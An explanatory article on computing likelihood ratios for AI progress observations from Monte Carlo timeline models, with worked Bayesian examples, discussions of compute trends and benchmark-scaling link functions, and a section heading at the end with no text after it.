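# Deriving likelihood ratios for AI developments from quantitative timeline models

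## Timeline models, arrival dates and likelihood ratios

A timeline model is a quantitative model that outputs a probability distribution over the arrival date of an AI milestone, meaning the date the milestone is reached. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain and predicted human-level AI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Current models have many more parts than Moravec's and give a range of dates instead of a single one.

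A model detailed enough to predict an arrival date usually also makes predictions that we can check sooner, such as how well AI will do on a particular test by next December. If a good result is more probable in futures where the milestone comes early than in futures where it comes late, it is evidence for an early date. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

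A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how probabilities should change with new information, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of its rival. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, a chapter of a statistics text, gives this form:

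posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

In an example with invented numbers, the short hypothesis is that some milestone arrives before 2032, and the long hypothesis is that it arrives in 2032 or later, or never. A forecaster gives the short hypothesis 25%, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. Then an AI system passes a hard exam. The probability of a pass by that date was 60% under the short hypothesis and 30% under the long one. The likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 3, and the probability of the short hypothesis rises to 2/(2 + 3) = 40%.

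A fail would also have been informative. It had probabilities of 40% and 70% under the two hypotheses, a ratio of about 0.57, which would have lowered the forecaster's probability from 25% to 16%. Before the exam, the forecaster should have expected a pass with probability 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 37.5%. The average of 40% and 16%, weighted by the chances of a pass and a fail, is the original 25%. A forecaster who plans to raise their probability after a pass but leave it unchanged after a fail has therefore made an arithmetical mistake.

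The size of the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It would have been the same if they had been 6% and 3%. If both had been 1%, the pass would have been very surprising, but the forecaster would still be at 25%, because the ratio is 1. Similarly, a spectacular AI result that was about equally improbable under early and late arrival barely changes the odds between them, whereas a dull figure for chip shipments, with a probability of 20% under one hypothesis and 5% under the other, quadruples the odds in favor of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts the principle strongly: likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence".

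One common mistake is to swap the conditional probabilities. In the example, the probability of a pass given early arrival is 60%, but the probability of early arrival given a pass is 40%. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

The other mistake is to forget which hypotheses are being compared. A ratio between "before 2030" and "after 2040" gives no information about the decade between. A harder case is the catch-all hypothesis, "something nobody has thought of". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a catch-all almost never has a likelihood that anyone can calculate, so a posterior probability holds only among the listed hypotheses, and it is an upper limit once others are possible. "Before 2032" and "2032 or later" together cover every date. But the 60% and the 30% came from a particular picture of how AI develops, and the catch-all is then the possibility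 that this picture is wrong.

### What a timeline model consists of

Most timeline models count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training a large model takes so many that forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, an illustrated guide to one of the best-known timeline models.

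A typical model starts with input trends. Developers spend more on each training run, a dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute is the training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. It measures how much computation the base year's methods would have needed to do as well.

In the model that Epoch AI describes, spending doubles every two years after 2025, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. If efficiency doubles every two and a half years, these trends add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, until the trends reach the model's limits. Those rates date from 2020 and look slow now. *Artificial General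 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, puts the growth of training computation alone at fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010.

Effective compute is not itself an ability, so the second part of the model is a link from effective compute to what AI can do. Researchers measure ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Two summary measures recur in timeline work:

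- The time horizon is the human working time of tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks together. Two models pin it down: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports.

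A time horizon in hours of human work is easier to understand than an ECI score of, say, 150. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the ECI can pool many benchmarks that have nothing to do with task length, because it isn't tied to an outside unit like hours.

The third part is the compute threshold, the effective compute at which the milestone arrives. Given a starting level, a growth rate and a threshold, the arrival date follows by division. Nobody knows the growth rate or the threshold, so modellers use the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter, simulates one future, called a run, and repeats this many times. The spread of arrival dates across the runs is the model's forecast. In a toy version with invented inputs, effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, three thresholds are equally probable, and so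 are two growth rates.

| Compute threshold (FLOP) | Growth per year (orders of magnitude) | Years needed | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 1.0 | 3 | 2030 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.5 | 6 | 2033 |
| 10³² | 1.0 | 5 | 2032 |
| 10³² | 0.5 | 10 | 2037 |
| 10³⁶ | 1.0 | 9 | 2036 |
| 10³⁶ | 0.5 | 18 | 2045 |

Arrival comes before 2035 in three of the six runs, so this model gives arrival before 2035 a probability of 50%. Each run also contains a history of the years before arrival. The likelihood ratio for an observation compares the fraction of early-arrival runs in which it occurs with the fraction of late-arrival runs in which it occurs.

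### Four kinds of model

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the human brain as a guide to the compute threshold for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The model combines the three input trends with six estimates of how much computation such a system would need, with medians from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. It outputs the probability that some project can afford enough computation by a given year. Epoch AI lists the results as roughly 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

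Models of automated research add a feedback loop. Once AI does part of the work of AI research, algorithms improve faster, effective compute rises faster, and AI can do still more of the work. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE set the threshold much as Cotra did and then simulate the loop, using as an input how many research tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. The AI Futures Project's model also has a loop but uses different milestones, the first of which is the automated coder. This arrives when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding help. The model outputs the path of research speed over time, along with the dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead combined the model with their own judgement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their medians for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo,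 January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Task-horizon extrapolation is much simpler. It produces a date from past measurements of the time horizon, mostly by the evaluation group METR, and a guess at the horizon that corresponds to the milestone. If, for illustration, the horizon is now 16 hours and the milestone needs 2,000 hours, about a working year, the horizon must grow by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. That takes about four years at the doubling time of seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, and a little over two years at a doubling time of four months. The weak point is the guess about the required horizon. Kokotajlo has asked whether one month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years, a difference of about ten doublings. Partly for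 this reason, Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. In Kokotajlo's figures, uplift is 2 today, the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

Benchmark scaling models use the scores and training compute of existing AI systems to predict the score of a larger one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, models a score as a function of the gap between the system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a separate slope for each benchmark. It treats capability as a single number for simplicity, but acknowledges that this isn't really accurate. On their own, these models give no arrival date except the date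 of reaching a given score. They become timeline models when a compute threshold is added, and they are useful here mainly because they translate effective compute into benchmark scores, which people can observe.

The milestones are not interchangeable, so a likelihood ratio means very little without a named milestone. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A result on a coding benchmark could easily have a ratio of 3 between early and late automated coders and a ratio close to 1 between early and late automation of all labour.

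### Likelihoods from a model or from intuition

People update on AI news all the time without any of this. Why bother with a model?

The best reason, I would have said from the arithmetic alone, is consistency.

 

A forecaster who guesses that a development is 60% likely if arrival is early and 30% likely if arrival is late may unknowingly make assumptions about growth that contradict the ones behind the arrival dates. In a model, the same parameters produce both the dates and the probabilities, and anyone who disagrees with the likelihood ratio can find the parameter responsible. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defends modelling on similar grounds, arguing that it is hard to combine so many considerations without a quantitative framework.

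The same post tentatively suggests that trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. Recent evidence for this is mixed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. But Todd's own figures for a "continuation of trend" also implied slower progress than occurred.

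Formal models have had the same trouble. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI assistance accounted for a 1.7-times speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the team's model-based distributions had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Because that number was on record, the team had to look for what had gone wrong in the model, whereas an intuitive forecaster could have claimed afterwards to have half expected the speed-up. The probability is an average over early and late runs, so it is not a likelihood ratio, which depends on how the few runs that match the observed speed-up divide between early and late.

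Timeline models still rely on intuition. The AI Futures Project bases only some of its parameter values on data and calls the rest intuitive guesses. Bayes' rule makes the updating objective, but it is still applied to subjective inputs.

The essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* raises a deeper objection. It accepts explicit updating as a method but argues that most of the benefit comes from the work done before reaching the final number. To say how probable an observation is under a hypothesis, one has to "mentally inhabit" a world where the hypothesis is true, in enough mechanical detail to work out what else would happen there. This is easy for a biased coin but very hard for someone else's theory of AI. One also needs at least one concrete hypothesis, and preferably two, that can explain most of what has already happened. On this view, two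 people who disagree about AI will learn more by going through each step of an update than by comparing their final probabilities.

A timeline model meets part of this demand, because each run fixes all the parameters and shows what happens in any year. But "arrival before 2032" covers a mixture of runs rather than a single mechanism. Some have fast growth, some a low threshold, and some strong automation of research, and these lead to different observations. Someone who reports a ratio without examining the mixture has calculated it without understanding what produces it. A model also can't represent possibilities that its builders left out. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, largely because of unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data that it did not simulate.

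The essay's remaining requirement is to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. For example, suppose AI does well on two coding benchmarks and each result alone has a ratio of 2. Multiplying them gives 4, which would raise a forecaster with prior odds of 1 to 3 to a probability of 57%. But if the benchmarks test nearly the same skill, the second result was almost certain after the first under either hypothesis, so the joint ratio is barely above 2 and the right probability is close to 40%. A model can handle this better than a list of remembered impressions because the forecaster can count the runs in which both results occur. This works only if the model includes a common cause of the two scores, since drawing each score independently would count the same evidence twice.

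## Computing a likelihood ratio from a model's runs

Getting a likelihood ratio out of a Monte Carlo model is mostly a matter of counting runs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the observation and its date. "AI gets much better at coding" is too vague to look up in a run. "Some AI has an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on 31 December 2027" is precise enough.
2. Choose a milestone and the dates that define short and long, and split the runs by arrival date. A run that arrives between the two dates belongs to neither group.
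3. Find the share of each group in which the observation occurs.
4. Divide the short group's share by the long group's share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 of a model's 10,000 runs are short and 5,000 are long, and that the observation occurs in 1,200 of the short runs and 1,000 of the long ones. Those shares are 40% and 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The group sizes give the model's prior odds, 3 to 5, and don't affect the ratio. A forecaster whose probability of early arrival is lower than the model's can use their own prior odds with the same ratio if they accept the mix of runs inside each group. Someone who doubts early arrival because they expect a higher compute threshold would draw different runs, and might get a different ratio.

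The share of runs in which the observation occurs estimates its average probability across the model's parameter settings. *Bayesian Model Comparison Using Bayes Factors*, a textbook chapter, defines the probability of data under a model as this average, with each setting weighted by its prior probability. Random draws apply the weights automatically, because probable settings come up more often. Splitting the runs into early and late arrival restricts each average to the settings that lead to that outcome. If each run gives the observation a probability, such as 70%, instead of a yes or no, the forecaster averages those probabilities.

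Comparing a model's early and late runs can also help forecasters decide what to watch for. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters. In runs that reach 99% automation around 2030, human and AI coders together have much less computing power per coder than today, while in runs that reach it around 2035 they have about the same. Under this model, a fall in compute per coder would therefore be evidence for the earlier date, but measuring it would first require a way to count AI coders.

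### A case where forecasters did half the calculation

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The scenario included a graph of rising time horizons. When new OpenAI models fell on the curve, two of the scenario's authors, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, cited this as support, though Kokotajlo added that it was much too early to tell. A critic who writes as titotal then objected that the project's timeline model had not produced the curve.

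In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the model's builders compared the published curve with actual runs of the model. They kept only the runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and looked for a central run, one that stayed close to the rest. The published curve was at the fringe of these runs, with higher time horizons in 2025 than the central run. The builders concluded that the OpenAI results, which were above the central run, were stronger evidence for short timelines than they had originally suggested, but still minor evidence.

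That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the March 2027 runs alone. A time horizon above the central run could be just as rare among runs that arrive in 2035, in which case the ratio would be 1. The builders also needed to count how often such a result occurred in the later runs.

### Comparing two models

Comparing two separate models requires a different calculation, in which the hypotheses are "model A is right" and "model B is right", and each probability is an average over all of one model's runs, whatever their arrival dates. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities a Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, point out that neither model has to be a special case of the other. In one example, they examine whether days of high ozone in Houston became rarer between 1974 and 1986 by comparing models of no change, a gradual decline and an abrupt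 decline, so the models themselves are the hypotheses of interest.

A timeline model usually doesn't correspond to a single hypothesis about when a development will arrive. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced an earlier model whose median dates for a superhuman coder were 2027 to 2028. The new model's median was 2032, mainly because the team changed how it modelled the automation of AI research. A Bayes factor between these models would show which one predicted the data better. But both models produce some early runs and some late ones, so it would not be a likelihood ratio between early and late arrival.

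Two sets of parameters in one model can also differ widely and still give an observation nearly the same probability. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) disagreed about the 80% time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. But both started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and they gave similar probabilities to the doubling time getting shorter. A time horizon measured a year later would therefore have been about equally probable under either set of parameters, and the likelihood ratio between the two forecasters would have been close to 1. If either forecaster's runs had instead been split by arrival date, a high measurement would have favoured early arrival over late, because runs with fast doubling tend to arrive sooner.

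A forecaster who takes two models seriously should pool their runs before splitting them by arrival date. Suppose model A gives short arrival a probability of 60% and model B gives it 20%. An observation has a probability of 50% in A and 25% in B, regardless of arrival date. The Bayes factor is 2 in favour of A, but the likelihood ratio between short and long arrival is 1 within each model. If the forecaster trusts the models equally, three quarters of the short runs in the pool come from A, but only a third of the long runs do. The observation then occurs in about 44% of the short runs and 33% of the long ones, so the correct likelihood ratio for short against long arrival is about 1.3.

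The AI Futures Project already builds a pool of this kind. In its second-quarter update for 2026, it set the effective compute needed for an automated coder in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. Each author then chose weights for mixing the three forecasts. The Bayes factor is still the right tool for judging which of the three methods deserves more weight.

### An example with six cases

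All the inputs here are illustrative. Effective compute grows by either 0.8 or 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The gap between today's effective compute and the compute threshold is 4, 8 or 12 orders of magnitude. All six combinations are equally likely. A short timeline means arrival within 5 years, and a long one means arrival in 10 years or more.

The observation is that effective compute grows at least tenfold this year. Growth in a single year varies around its trend, so the observation is possible in every case. Its probability is 0.9 if the trend is fast and 0.1 if the trend is slow.

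| Growth per year (orders) | Gap (orders) | Years to arrival | Group | Probability of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 3.3 | Short | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 | Short | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 6.7 | Neither | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10 | Long | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10 | Long | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 15 | Long | 0.1 |

Between fast and slow growth, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. For arrival dates, the calculation is:

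- Short: (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50
- Long: (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.37
- Likelihood ratio: 0.50/0.37 ≈ 1.4

The observation favours fast growth by 9 to 1, but it is much weaker evidence for a short timeline because the short and long groups don't differ much in growth. Growth is fast in half of the short cases and a third of the long ones, so even learning for certain that growth was fast would give a ratio of only (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. Arrival dates in this model depend more on the gap, which varies by a factor of three while growth varies by a factor of 1.5, and a year of growth provides no information about where the threshold is. If the forecaster already knew that the gap was 8 orders, arrival would take 6.7 years with fast growth or 10 years with slow growth, and the observation would favour the earlier date by the full 9 to 1.

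The observation raises the odds of short against long arrival by a factor of 1.4 without making short arrival more probable. Before the observation, short arrival has a probability of 1/3, long arrival 1/2 and the case in between 1/6. Afterwards, long arrival falls to 37% and the case in between rises to 30%, but short arrival stays at exactly 1/3. The odds change only because long arrival has become less likely. A forecaster who announced "an update towards short timelines" would be correct about the odds, but could mislead readers into thinking that the probability of short arrival had risen.

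If the observation does not occur, the probabilities are 0.50 for short and (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.63 for long. The ratio is then about 0.8, which slightly favours long arrival.

This small model's ratio is also very sensitive to the boundaries, because three of its cases arrive at exactly 5 or 10 years. If short meant *less* than 5 years, only the fast case with a gap of 4 would qualify, and the ratio would be 0.9/0.37 ≈ 2.5. If long also meant *more* than 10 years, only the slow case with a gap of 12 would remain in the long group, and the ratio would be 9. In a model with continuous parameters, the ratio won't jump like this, but it still depends on the chosen dates, so it is worth calculating for several pairs.

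### Tail probabilities and densities

"At least one order of growth" covers every result from 1.0 upwards, so its probability is a tail probability, the area under one end of a distribution. But the forecaster often learns the exact figure. The probability that a continuous quantity takes any exact value is zero, so step 3 would give 0/0.

The solution is to use a narrow interval around the value. As the interval shrinks, both probabilities approach zero, but their ratio approaches the ratio of the two probability densities at that value. A density is the probability per unit of the quantity, or the height of the distribution's curve at a point.

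The two kinds of ratio can differ a lot. In the six-case example, if each year's growth is normally distributed around its trend, a standard deviation of 0.156 orders of magnitude reproduces the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| What the forecaster learns about growth | Ratio, fast to slow | Ratio, short to long |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.0 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Exactly 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1.1 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
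| Exactly 1.2 | 27 | 1.4 |

Growth of exactly 1.0 is halfway between the trends of 0.8 and 1.2, so it is no evidence for either. "At least 1.0" favours fast growth because it includes figures such as 1.2 and 1.3, which are much more probable under the fast trend. A forecaster who knows the figure was exactly 1.0 has ruled out those higher figures, so they can't count as evidence for fast growth.

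Doctors have long had trouble with this distinction. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) works through a blood sugar test for diabetes. A result of 98 mg/dL or more is 12 times as likely in a person with diabetes as in a healthy person, but a result of exactly 98 is only 2.68 times as likely. In a population where 10% have diabetes, the ratio of 12 raises a patient's probability of having it to 57%, while the ratio of 2.68 raises it to only about 23%. The lower figure is the right one for a patient whose result is known to be 98. For a result between 93 and 98, the paper gives a ratio of 1.17.

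The likelihood should reflect everything the forecaster knows about the result. If the forecaster knows only that a question resolved "yes", the likelihood is a tail probability. If a company publishes a score, the likelihood is the density at that score. If the company has rounded the score to the nearest five points, the likelihood is the probability of the whole five-point range.

The simplest way to estimate a density from runs is to count those that land in a band around the observed value, using the same band for both groups so that its width cancels. A narrow band catches few runs, but widening it can mix in results with quite different ratios. Fitting a smooth curve to the simulated results helps, but *A Note on Simulation-Based Inference by Matching Random Features* (2021) warns that such density estimates suffer from the curse of dimensionality. If a band catches 10% of runs on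 one benchmark, matching four independent benchmarks leaves one run in 10,000. When the model specifies how results scatter around each run's prediction, the forecaster can avoid bands by calculating the density of the observed value in every run and averaging within each group.

### Monte Carlo error

A finite number of runs gives only an estimate of the ratio. The error is easiest to calculate on the logarithm of the ratio, where it is roughly symmetric. If the observation occurs in *a* of *m* short runs and *b* of *n* long runs, and the runs are independent, then:

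standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 short runs and 20 of 4,000 long runs are hits. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 4. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(0.05 − 0.001 + 0.05 − 0.00025) ≈ 0.314. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.616, either way on the log scale. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^0.616 ≈ 1.85 gives a range of about 2.2 to 7.4.

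Nearly all of the error comes from the two counts of 20, even with 5,000 runs in total. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and narrow the range to about 2.9 to 5.4. A ratio from a handful of runs is almost worthless. METR's graphs of its simpler model show 40 runs each, which is enough to see how the model behaves. If ten of those runs were short and ten long, with six hits among the short runs and three among the long, the ratio would be 2 with a range of roughly 0.7 to 5.9.

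The estimate is also slightly biased. *An Investigation into the Distribution of Ratios of Particle Solver-based Likelihoods* (2025) found a clear bias in likelihood ratios from noisy simulations, and the bias shrank as the simulation error did. In the example above, 15 hits among the long runs instead of 20 would raise the ratio from 4 to 5.3, but 25 hits would lower it only to 3.2. The average estimate is therefore about 5% too high. The paper suggests using the estimated variance to decide how many more simulations to run, which is sensible here too.

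If the long group has no hits, the estimated ratio is infinite and the formula fails. A common rule of thumb is that the 95% upper limit on the true share is 3 divided by the number of runs. For no hits in 4,000 runs, the limit is 0.075%, so a short share of 2% would imply a ratio of at least about 27. Relying on a ratio that large would be unwise because it depends on the model's extreme runs, where its assumptions are usually weakest.

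These calculations don't measure whether the model is good. A million runs would remove almost all the Monte Carlo error but would not correct any mistaken assumptions.

### Common errors

**Choosing the observation after seeing it.** Suppose a forecaster follows 20 independent benchmarks, each with a 10% chance of a sudden jump this year under the short hypothesis and a 5% chance under the long one. A jump on a benchmark the forecaster named in advance has a likelihood ratio of 2. But if they wait for the results and then pick a benchmark that jumped, they have observed only that at least one of the 20 did. That had a probability of 88% under short and 64% under long, so the ratio is 1.4. If exactly one benchmark jumped, the 19 that didn't are evidence too, and the ratio for the full set of results is about 0.7, which favours long timelines.

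Model builders can introduce a similar error when they choose parameters. If they have already adjusted the growth rate to fit a benchmark result, the runs reflect that result, and updating on it counts it twice. Builders may also lean towards parameters that give the dates they expect. The AI Futures Project tried to avoid this in its second-quarter update by choosing parameters without looking at the model's results, although it disclosed that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

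Only the arrival date should decide which group a run belongs to. In the six-case example, using the observation of fast growth to define the short-timelines group would give a ratio of 9 instead of the correct 1.4. It would also put a case that takes 10 years in that group.

The error is harder to spot when the milestone and the observation are nearly the same thing. Suppose the automated coder arrives, by a model's definition, when coding uplift reaches 20, and the short hypothesis is arrival by the end of 2028. The observation "uplift has reached 20 by the end of 2028" then has a probability of 1 under the short hypothesis and 0 under the long one, because it is the same event as arrival by that date. An uplift of 15 by then would also have a very high ratio, and much of it would come from the builders' decision to define the milestone by uplift.

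**Counting runs that have already reached the milestone.** Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% ranges for a superhuman coder began in 2025, so at least a tenth of their runs had one by the end of that year. Nobody had built one by then, so anyone using the model today has to condition on that by dropping those runs. They are mostly the fastest runs, so keeping them tends to inflate the share of short runs in which the observation occurs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 short runs have already reached the milestone, and the observation occurs in 90 of them but in only 270 of the other 900. Keeping all 1,000 gives a share of 36% instead of 30%. If the long group's share is 15%, the ratio is 2.4 when it should be 2.

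Runs that reach the milestone between today and the observation date are still possible and should stay in the calculation. However, a simulation may stop at the milestone or soon after it, leaving no value for the observation date. METR, for example, cuts off its runs at 99.9999% automation to keep the arithmetic stable. A program may record a run that ended early as a miss, although the observation was often most likely to occur in such runs.

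## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute

Each run of a compute-based timeline model contains a figure for effective compute in every year, but companies publish benchmark scores instead. To calculate the probability of a score in a given run, a forecaster needs a link function, a formula that converts an internal quantity such as effective compute into something observable. The link function must also include a spread of possible results around its best guess, because otherwise each run would give any score a probability of either 0 or 1.

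### Fitting an S-curve to compute

The simplest way to predict benchmark scores from training compute is to plot the scores of existing AI systems against the logarithm of their training compute and fit an S-shaped curve. Scores stay near the guessing level while a benchmark is much too hard, then rise and level off near 100%. The usual curve is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is a linear function of the logarithm of compute.

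The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p, because they turn the S-curve into a straight line. Suppose a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 20% and one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 35% (invented numbers). Their log-odds are −1.39 and −0.62, so multiplying compute by ten adds 0.77. Extending the line gives scores of 54% at 10²⁶ FLOP (log-odds 0.15) and 71% at 10²⁷ FLOP (log-odds 0.92).

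The method works much less well at the bottom of the curve. If the two scores had been 2% and 4%, the forecast for two orders of magnitude later would be 15%. A second score of 3% would make it 7%, and a second score of 5% would make it 26%. The forecast varies almost fourfold when the second score moves one percentage point either way, which might be a couple of lucky answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the same problem with the newest benchmarks. Few systems do well on them yet, so its estimates of their difficulty are uncertain and probably too high.

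A forecaster can also set the curve's lower and upper limits wrongly. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, so the curve should start there. Mistakes in the answer key bring the upper limit below 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for most of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A perfect system would have scored about 57% on that part, so a curve with a ceiling of 100% would eventually have predicted scores that were too high.

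### Predicting the loss first

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, or piece of text. Loss falls much more smoothly with compute than benchmark scores rise, so some researchers predict the loss first and then predict the score from the loss. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give the common formula for the first step:

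loss ≈ E + A/s^α + B/t^β

Here *s* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *t* is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large *s* and *t* became. Researchers estimate the other constants from smaller training runs. Training compute is about 6 × *s* × *t*. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, which gives the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP mentioned earlier.

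Suppose E is 1.70, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. With α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, ten times the compute, divided evenly between size and data, shrinks the two terms to 0.054 and 0.116, and the loss falls to 1.87. If that fall raises a benchmark score from 30% to 50%, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss, about 1%, moves the predicted score by about 6 points.

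Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used the two-step method to predict the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The prediction extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

But *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) identified a reason multiple-choice scores can be hard to predict this way. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% gets the question right if every wrong option is below 30%, but wrong if one of them is at 31%. Loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, not on how the rest is divided among the wrong ones.

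### Latent capability and the ECI

Both methods assume that the same amount of compute produces the same result whoever uses it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) dropped this assumption in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They modeled the scores of many public models as the result of a few unobserved capabilities (latent variables), and let families of models, such as Meta's Llama series, differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

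Cai and colleagues object that this approach needs a separate coefficient for each pair of model family and benchmark, which makes it hard to interpret and poor at prediction. Their alternative gives each family a starting level in several skills, such as mathematics or following instructions. Model size and training data then add to those skills by the same formula in every family. Each benchmark weights the skills differently, and a logistic function turns the weighted total into an expected score. Actual scores scatter around the expected score, so the method can produce prediction intervals for untested models. Cai and colleagues fitted it to hundreds of open models on 12 benchmarks and found that patterns specific to each skill described the data better than one overall scaling law.

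The family's starting level is hard to set in timeline work because a leading system in 2029 may well belong to a family that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster would then have to draw the starting level from the spread among past families. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families, so an interval for a future family depends on the assumption that the new family will resemble past ones.

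The Epoch Capabilities Index is simpler because it has only one latent capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Capability is the system's ECI score, and difficulty is on the same scale. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the others are calculated from the formula.

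| ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 161 | 78% | 96% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 176 | 92% | 99.8% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 15 points a year, that is more than two years for WeirdML and about ten months for ARC-AGI.

A single score cannot show that a system is stronger in some fields than in others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, but 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering alone. For two benchmarks with a difficulty of 167 and a slope of 0.21, one in each field, the overall ECI predicts 45% on both, while the separate figures predict 65% in mathematics and 35% in software engineering. The index also overestimates systems that developers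 have trained towards particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

### From effective compute to ECI points

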